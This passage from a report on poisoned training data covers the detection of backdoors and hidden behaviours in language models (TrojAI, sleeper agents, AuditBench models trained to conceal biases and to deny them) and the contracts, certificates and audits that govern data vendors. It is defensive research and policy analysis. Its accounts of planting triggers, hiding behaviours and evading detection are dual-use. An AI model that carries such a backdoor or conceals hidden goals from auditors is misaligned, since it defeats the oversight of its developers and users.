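Two methods outperformed the others. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but the signs faded as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models in later rounds.

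In the language-model round of April 2024, the testers scored detectors on a scale where 1 means ranking every backdoored model above every clean one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best entries from four teams scored 1, but all the backdoors in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Less reliable backdoors mattered much less in an earlier round on question-answering models, where scores typically fell by less than 0.05.

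Twelve models is a small sample, but the result is awkward for data buyers. The testers controlled the training and could make a backdoor as strong as they liked. If a supplier alters a small part of one delivery and the model is then trained on clean data from other sources, the backdoor is more likely to work only some of the time. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets many tries, as Hu and colleagues showed in experiments with command-line agents.

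Reese and colleagues report other limits:

- The programme tested no models with more than about seven billion weights, and none that reason at length or act as agents.
- Detectors tended to fit the round they were built for. Changes in the learning rate or the length of training could upset them.
- Clean models often had "natural" weaknesses, shortcuts learned by accident that looked like backdoors and caused false alarms.
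- Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor with certainty without harming the model.

They describe large language models as an unsolved problem, for which the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible.

A developer testing its own model has some advantages that TrojAI's teams lacked. It has the training data and knows the learning rate and training schedule. It can also train a comparison model without the data from a suspect delivery, which the buyer of a finished model cannot do.

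### Searching for an unknown cue

Later work has made progress on finding a cue that the tester doesn't know. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, needs no assumptions about the cue or the hidden behaviour, and no retraining. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Detection was harder when the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The scanner recovered a working cue in most but not all of six such models.

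The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the results do not show that the scanner would work on a much larger commercial model.

An investigator may find text related to a hidden cue more easily than the cue itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports tests of a method on a public copy of the "sleeper agent" models, which switch to hostile replies when a prompt begins with a certain marker about deployment. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest. None of those phrases set off the behaviour, but an investigator who saw them would know where to look next. On another model, which dropped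 its safety rules for text placed between two passages of Shakespeare, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

A developer can also try to detect a backdoor when it activates. TrojAI's testers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal signals of 40 language models. The probes recognised an active backdoor with an average score of 0.935 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. These probes had to be trained on examples of the cue, which a buyer would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites other probes that scored above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models without any examples of the cue. Probes like these would not reveal a backdoor before release, but they can run while customers use the model and might stop the backdoor from doing much damage.

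### Biases without a cue

Backdoor scanners search for a cue that triggers the altered behaviour, but some of the most plausible tampering doesn't use one. For example, tampering could make a model recommend one company whenever it summarises a review, or always speak well of one government. To detect this, an auditor would have to ask the model about the right subject.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI auditor can find hidden behaviours in trained models. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and taught the models not to admit to it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then questioned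 each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by using a helper model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal signals did less well overall. Some behaviours were easy to spot. For example, chat alone exposed a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts.

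The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained half of the models on documents that described the behaviour and the other half on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on the models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on the models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when they had also had the stronger training in concealment. Licensed archives consist of documents, while contractors mostly write demonstrations. If the pattern holds for purchased data, tampering by contractors would be harder to find by questioning the model than tampering with archives.

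A tampered delivery could be harder or easier to detect than the behaviours in AuditBench. The researchers used 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents for each behaviour, far more than one contractor could supply, so a real alteration would probably have a weaker effect on the model. But the AuditBench models often readily disclosed their behaviour when asked directly until the researchers trained them not to, and a contractor who supplied a few dozen examples would be unlikely to manage that training. Every AuditBench model also had a behaviour to find, so the test cannot show how often the investigator would report a problem in a clean model.

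Draganov and colleagues altered training data, then audited the models trained on it. None of the data checks could reliably stop the tampering. The model audits sometimes identified it, but did worse when the change was a backdoor. The researchers recommend combining records of where data came from, audits of whole datasets and tests of the finished model.

### From a suspicious model to a bad delivery

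A developer that finds something wrong with a model still has to work out which delivery caused it. By then the developer has paid for the training, and TrojAI's experience suggests that it could not be sure of repairing the model. The cleanest remedy is to retrain without the bad data, which is possible only if the engineers labelled each entry with its vendor and batch.

Buyers could test for altered data before the main training run by fine-tuning a small model on each delivery separately and testing that model. Altered examples that make up one in a million of the full training set might be one in 10,000 of their own delivery. If the small model misbehaved, the buyer would know which vendor to ask before spending money on the main run.

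A small test model might miss what a large one would learn, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor was much weaker in their smallest model. A scanner that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models would also raise about ten false alarms in 200 deliveries, perhaps against a single real case, so the buyer would need a second, independent check before accusing anyone.

### A blind trial

Banerjee and Aarne consider both data auditing and model auditing significantly underdeveloped, and nobody has compared the two on the same purchased data. A buyer can measure how well its inspectors detect alterations by planting altered work with its own vendors, but comparing data auditing with model auditing requires a larger trial.

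An independent body could prepare 160 deliveries of the kind vendors sell, such as sets of 10,000 example answers, and alter half of them. The alterations should include backdoors and biases, in varying amounts, with a few made by people who know which checks will be used. One group would inspect only the files, and a separate group would test only models trained on them. Neither group would know how many deliveries were altered, and both would have the same budget. Eighty altered deliveries would usually be enough to distinguish a method that catches 80 per cent of them from one that catches 60 per cent. The 80 clean deliveries would show how often each method wrongly flags unaltered data.

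The organisers of a trial of purchased data would have to confirm that each alteration had changed the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in an experiment. Under criteria set in advance, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only 7 of the 13 passed, so a tester who found nothing in one of the other six could have been right. The organisers should report alterations that had no effect separately, because a file inspector who spots one has still found a dishonest supplier.

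TrojAI shows that a public body can run this kind of contest with hidden test sets, and AuditBench shows that researchers can build and release dozens of altered models. Fine-tuning 160 models of 14 billion weights is affordable, but larger models would be expensive. A trial at that size would leave the largest commercial models untested, so at least one developer would have to repeat part of it on its own systems. If the testers caught most of the biases that the inspectors missed, buyers could reasonably read less of the data and spend the money on testing models. If both groups missed the same biases, buyers would have to rely on controlling who can write the data.

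## What contracts, certificates and audits can establish

Buyers who can't reliably find altered data by inspection have to rely partly on the seller's promises and on third-party checks of the seller. Contracts between data vendors and AI developers are seldom public, so lawyers' advice is the best guide to what they contain. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, an article by the British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, recommends warranties of data integrity, a right to audit, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit division of liability. The firm thinks such terms are more realistic than cleaning up afterwards, because developers often have to retrain a poisoned model instead of patching it. The article gives no sample contract wording and is written mainly for businesses that buy AI systems, but the same terms suit data purchases.

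### The usual terms

A contract term protects the buyer only if the buyer can observe a breach, trace it to someone and recover money for it.

| Term | Can the buyer observe a breach? | Can the buyer trace it? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of origin | Sometimes, from outside records | To the seller | The seller, if it still exists |
| Warranty of human authorship, or a ban on AI use | Across many items, rarely in one | To an account | The vendor, usually by redoing the work |
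| Duties passed to subcontractors | Hardly ever | Only with the vendor's records | The vendor, if it agreed to answer for them |
| Notice of security breaches | Only if the vendor discovers the breach | To the vendor | Often nobody, unless the contract sets a sum |
| Right to audit | Yes, because a refusal is obvious | To the vendor | Often nobody, though the buyer can leave |
| Acceptance period | Only faults that appear in time | To the delivery | The vendor, by a refund or rework |
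| Indemnity | Yes, when somebody sues the buyer | Depends on the claim | The vendor, up to a limit |

A warranty is a promise that something is true, and whoever gives it owes compensation if it is false. Sellers often promise only that a statement is true "to the best of their knowledge", in which case the buyer must also prove that the seller knew it was false. If the seller is a failed start-up, nobody may be left to honour the warranty once the company has paid its creditors and dissolved. To guard against this, a buyer could hold back part of the price for a year, or insist on a warranty from the broker.

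Bans on AI use are hard to enforce for individual answers. The detector that Veselovsky and colleagues trained for medical summaries was wrong up to 3 per cent of the time, so it might flag 30 of 1,000 honest answers. A buyer could not prove a breach from one flagged answer, but 100 flags in 1,000 would be strong evidence that some contractors had broken the rule. A contract could therefore name a test and a maximum share of flagged answers, and require the vendor to redo the work if a delivery exceeds it.

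Vendors can require their subcontractors to follow the developer's rules, but each contract binds only the companies that signed it. If a staffing firm lets its workers share accounts, the developer normally has a claim against the vendor, and the vendor has one against the staffing firm. The developer needs the vendor to name every subcontractor and accept full responsibility for their work. Otherwise, the vendor may argue that passing the rules on was enough.

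A contract's definition of an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. If the contract defines an incident as a leak of personal information, the vendor may not have to report an intruder who could edit ratings but copied nothing. A three-day deadline usually runs from the day the vendor discovers the breach, which could be months after the intruder got in.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, most often when an outsider sues. If a developer's customer sues over insecure code, an indemnity might cover the claim, but probably not the cost of retraining the model, because that is the developer's own expense.

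### A backdoor found a year late

Suppose a developer orders 10,000 example answers for $2 million. The contractors spend three hours on each answer at $45 an hour, so they receive $1.35 million, in line with the share that Mercor pays out. The developer has 60 days to test the answers and reject them. It finds nothing wrong, trains on them and releases the model. A year after that period ends, a researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes the model leave security checks out of the code it writes. Retraining costs $12 million, and the developer pays customers another $3 million.

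The developer can easily show that the backdoor exists by testing the trigger phrase and similar phrases many times. It then has to show where the backdoor came from. If it kept every delivery with a label for vendor and batch, it can search them for the phrase. Suppose it finds 60 answers containing the phrase, all from this order. The case is stronger if a small model trained with those answers has the backdoor and one trained without them does not. If the engineers merged the deliveries without labels, the claim probably fails because the developer can't trace the phrase to the vendor.

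The vendor may reply that someone at the developer inserted the answers. A stored copy that matches the checksum sent with the delivery would rebut this. The developer must then prove that the vendor broke a promise, which depends on how the promise was worded. If the vendor warranted that the data contained nothing designed to create hidden behaviour, it is liable no matter who wrote the answers. If it promised only reasonable care, it can point to its background checks, its monitoring software and the reviewers who approved all 60 answers.

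Suing the contractors would achieve little. The delivery file might trace the answers to three account codes, and the vendor might still have the names behind them. But one account may be rented, and another contractor may live in a country where a lawsuit is impractical. The three contractors each earned $2,700 for 20 altered answers and could not pay $15 million.

The amount the vendor owes depends largely on limits agreed before the work began. Commercial contracts often cap each side's liability at the fees paid and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

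| What the contract provides | The most the developer could recover of its $15 million loss |
|---|---|
| A refund or rework within 60 days, and no other remedy | Nothing |
| A warranty that outlasts acceptance, capped at the price | $2 million |
| The same warranty, capped at five times the price | $10 million |
| The same warranty with no cap | $15 million, if the vendor has the money and the court counts retraining as a direct loss |

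Suppose the developer has a 70 per cent chance of proving each disputed point: that the backdoor came from this order, that it was there on delivery, and that the vendor broke a promise. Its chance of proving all three is about 34 per cent. With liability capped at the price, the claim is worth about $690,000 before legal costs, less than 5 per cent of the loss. Raising the cap to five times the price would increase the claim's value to about $3.4 million. But a vendor that keeps $650,000 of a $2 million order has good reason to refuse a $10 million risk, or to charge much more for accepting it.

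Two changes would cost the vendor less. The acceptance period could start when the developer first trains on the data, since a developer may store a delivery for months. The vendor could also agree to keep its records for three years, because without them the developer can't identify who wrote the 60 answers.

No developer is known to have sued a vendor over altered data, so it is unclear how a court would treat these terms. The suits that followed the Mercor breach came from contractors. HR Dive lists claims of negligence, unjust enrichment, breach of implied contract, invasion of privacy and unfair competition, all over the loss of personal information. Even these suits put limited pressure on vendors. A Cornerstone Research survey cited by ComplianceHub.Wiki found that settlements over data breaches between 2018 and 2021 typically paid $1 to $5 per person. At that rate, 40,000 contractors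 would receive at most $200,000 in total, though ComplianceHub.Wiki expects the sensitivity of Mercor's data to push the figure higher.

### What a security certificate examines

Few customers have time to audit every supplier, so suppliers buy one audit and show the result to all their customers. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, the rules and mechanisms that protect its systems and data. It might check whether staff need a second form of identification to log in, and how quickly the supplier closes the accounts of people who leave. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Certification under ISO 27001, an international standard, covers a company's system for managing information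 security.

Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and with authorisation. An auditor could use it to confirm that a rating tool stores the answer a contractor clicked and lets only reviewers change it, but would not check whether the contractor answered honestly. Cox's anonymous saboteur could therefore have worked for a vendor with a clean report.

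A SOC 2 report is more useful for assessing risks from intruders and administrators, because the auditor examines which accounts can change data and which can only read it. Mercor's customers needed to know this after the breach.

Buyers often don't read these reports closely. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises them to ask which systems the audit covered, when the testing was done, what has changed since, who the auditor was, and whether the findings are plausible. A buyer of ratings should check that the audit covered the rating tool and the export system, because an audit of the vendor's office network has little bearing on the data. The buyer should also check whether the audit left out subcontractors, which SOC 2 rules allow.

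### The dispute over Delve

In 2026 a dispute arose over whether some of these reports described real audits. It concerned Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 and other certificates quickly and reached a valuation of $300 million. Its customers included LiteLLM, whose compromised software let intruders into Mercor.

In March 2026, an anonymous author who worked for a Delve customer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and passed the reports to firms that signed them without checking. The author also alleged that more than 99 per cent of recent customers used the same two audit firms. If the allegations are true, Delve broke the basic rule of such audits, that whoever sets up the controls must not also vouch for them.

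DeepDelver also described buying the service. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and the lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. Even if Delve had spent the whole fee on that test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. It wanted the certificate so that it could sell to its own customers, who would bear the risk if the certificate was wrong.

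The accusations rest partly on leaked documents. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which sides with the accuser, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error. Some similarity is normal because auditors reuse standard wording, but identical conclusions about hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain innocently.

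Delve denied the allegations. On 3 April its founders called them "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", The Tech reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Kaushik said the posts mixed invented claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. According to *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, a summary of the company's response, the founders alleged that someone had bought access to the platform to take internal data. Delve nevertheless halted all automation related to its audits, began rebuilding its network of auditors and offered customers free re-audits. A company could take these steps to reassure its customers whether or not the accusations were true.

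The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". A reporter for Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 customers named in the original article, and none of the handful who answered defended Delve. LiteLLM announced that it would drop Delve and get new certificates through another company, according to Briefly's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*.

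On 5 April, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran filed an amended complaint in a federal court in Texas against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports and that LiteLLM used its Delve certificates to reassure companies such as Mercor, which was not itself a Delve customer. The plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's change of certifier as an admission that the old certificates were inadequate, though any company might leave a certifier accused of fraud.

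The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that a proper audit would have prevented the breach. A genuine auditor might have approved the security scanner through which the hackers apparently got in. LiteLLM's second breach, in October, began with a mistake its staff made after the company left Delve.

Kocalar said in the spring that Delve was "not going anywhere", according to Infinity Compliance. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations, and the founders have not withdrawn their denial. To protect themselves in the meantime, buyers can ask for the full report instead of accepting a badge on a website, and confirm that the auditor is properly accredited. ComplianceHub.Wiki also suggests being suspicious of any supplier that got several certificates in under 60 days for less than $15,000.

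### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Unlike a certificate, which describes a company, a hash describes a particular file. It is a checksum designed so that nobody can practically produce a different file with the same value. A digital signature adds a secret key to the calculation, so anyone can verify that the holder of the key signed that exact file. Neither reveals changes made before the hash or signature was created.

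A signature also identifies a key, not the person using it. The hackers who altered LiteLLM in March used genuine credentials, and anyone who obtained a vendor's signing key could put valid signatures on altered ratings. If the rating tool signed each answer with the contractor's key, Victor's answers would carry the signature of the Canadian whose account he rented.

Hashes are more useful if the vendor computes them long before the export. The rating tool can hash each answer as the contractor submits it, then combine each day's hashes with the previous night's value. Each night, the vendor would send the buyer the result, which is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the answers. If anyone later changed an old rating, the recomputed values would no longer match the ones the buyer received. Reviewers could still make corrections, but the tool would have to record each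 one as a new entry and keep the original.

If Mercor had sent a buyer such a value on 23 March, the buyer could, after the breach, have checked every earlier rating without relying on Mercor's logs. Answers submitted while the intruder had access would be less certain, because the intruder might have changed them before the tool computed that night's value.

Provenance records show where data came from and what happened to it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends a manifest for each model that lists every dataset's exact version, origin (including any data broker), hashes, size, and each cleaning or conversion step. The coalition wants manifests to cover fine-tuning data too, so that outside auditors can use them. It also recommends a protected record of the mixture, meaning the share of training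 that each source receives. Someone could increase one vendor's influence by changing those shares without altering any data file.

A manifest is only as reliable as the people who fill it in. If a broker describes a founder's invented Slack messages as company records, the manifest will contain that false description, and every hash will still match. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects better tools for tracking all changes to a dataset since its creation, but its guidance, updated in March 2026, describes them as still in development. Such tools would reveal edits to a record but would not detect one that was false when it was created.

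### What the law makes developers disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on a European Commission form. They must state whether they have licensed data commercially from rights holders and which types, such as text or images, but they don't have to name the licensors. They can describe less well-known private datasets obtained from other third parties in general terms. The Commission's AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office is responsible for checking that developers publish an adequate summary, but it does not inspect the datasets for tampering.

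California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data and state whether the developer bought or licensed any, cleaned or modified them, or used synthetic data. The law does not assign an agency to check these statements and sets no penalty of its own, although a prosecutor might treat a false one as an unfair business practice. It also does not require developers to say how many contractors wrote the data or what checks they passed.

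### What a fuller audit would examine

An audit of purchased data would need records that a security certificate seldom covers, including the contractors' identities, edit logs, raw submissions and retained samples.

Raw submissions are the answers as contractors first entered them, before any reviewer changed them. A program can compare all 10,000 delivered answers with the raw versions, so this part of the audit needs no sampling. The edit log should record a name, a time and a reason for every difference. The auditor should also compare the database's own record of changes with the rating tool's log, since someone with a database password can change an answer without opening the tool.

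The auditor should also make this comparison in the other direction, checking for submitted answers that are missing from the delivered data. If contractors submitted 11,000 answers and the vendor dropped 1,000 of them, the auditor needs to know why. Someone could bias the data on a narrow subject without writing anything, by deleting the honest answers so that only a few biased ones remain.

To check identities, the auditor would compare each contractor's account with an identity document, a bank account and login locations. It would then call some contractors by video and ask them to redo a task. If 5 per cent of the accounts were rented, calling 60 randomly chosen contractors would give a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one rented account. The auditor would also notice if pay for several contractor accounts went to the same bank account, which might mean that one person controlled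 them all.

Retained samples are copies of the delivery and the raw submissions that someone other than the vendor keeps for several years. Drug makers likewise keep samples from each batch because a fault may be discovered long after the sale. In the case of the late backdoor, these copies would show whether the 60 answers already contained the phrase when the contractors submitted them. If they did, the dispute would involve three contractors rather than everyone with access to the vendor's systems.

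Even with all these records, an auditor could not tell whether a contractor with a real name and a clean log had written biased answers on purpose. But the buyer could use them to group the answers by their true authors and compare one person's work with everyone else's.

### Vendors' objections

Vendors can reasonably object that the audit would expose their contractors. Mercor already faces claims over the information it holds. *Mercor Data Breach*, published by Hausfeld, a law firm suing the company, alleges that Mercor had gathered recorded interviews and facial biometric data in one place. Another suit accuses Mercor of sharing background checks with its partners in breach of federal regulations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Giving identity files to every customer would expose a vendor to more such claims and create more copies that could be stolen.

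Extra monitoring risks exposing private information. White and Beltran allege that Mercor's software took random screenshots that captured contractors' bank details and other companies' confidential documents. An auditor doesn't need this information. A log of changes made inside the rating tool would be enough for most of the checks and would contain far less about the contractor.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a vendor may work for several rival developers at once, and an auditor sent by one might see another's instructions. A customer that learned the contractors' names could also hire the best ones directly. Vendors guard this information from each other too. Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former employee stole documents while being recruited by Mercor.

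The cost of an audit matters most for small orders. If auditing 10,000 answers took 200 hours at $250 an hour, it would cost $50,000, which is 2.5 per cent of the price of a $2 million order but half the price of a $100,000 order. Vendors would also have to change their tools to keep raw submissions, and would presumably pass on the expense.

An independent auditor could answer most of these objections by reviewing the identities and logs in confidence and giving the buyer only codes and findings. One audit could also serve several customers, who would share the cost. However, a vendor that chose and paid the auditor would have the same interest in an easy pass as the companies that allegedly bought reports through Delve. To reduce this conflict, the customers could choose the auditor jointly, with the vendor paying a fixed share of the fee whatever the result.

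### How to test the auditors

Researchers could measure how well audits work by planting faults in the vendors' records. With the consent of a few senior managers, they would take 60 ordinary projects and tamper with half. In some, a different person would take over a contractor's account. In others, an administrator would change ratings directly in the database, delete honest answers, or alter the export file after approval. A few contractors would write biased answers under their own names, which auditors of records would probably miss. The researchers would keep the original data and restore it before delivery.

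One team would do an ordinary SOC 2 examination of each vendor, and another would do the fuller audit of each project, without knowing which projects contained faults. The researchers would count the faults each team found, the faults it traced to the right account, the honest contractors it accused, and the hours it spent. If the fuller audit found most of the changes made after submission and the SOC 2 team found few, buyers would have a good reason to pay for the fuller audit.

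The Delve dispute suggests a cheaper way to test certificates alone. An accounting firm with no ties to Delve could re-examine 50 randomly chosen Delve customers and 50 companies certified through other firms, then publish how many of the controls described in each group's reports existed during the period covered. If the two groups had similar numbers of missing controls, the problem would extend well beyond Delve, and buyers would have to give less weight to every vendor's certificate.
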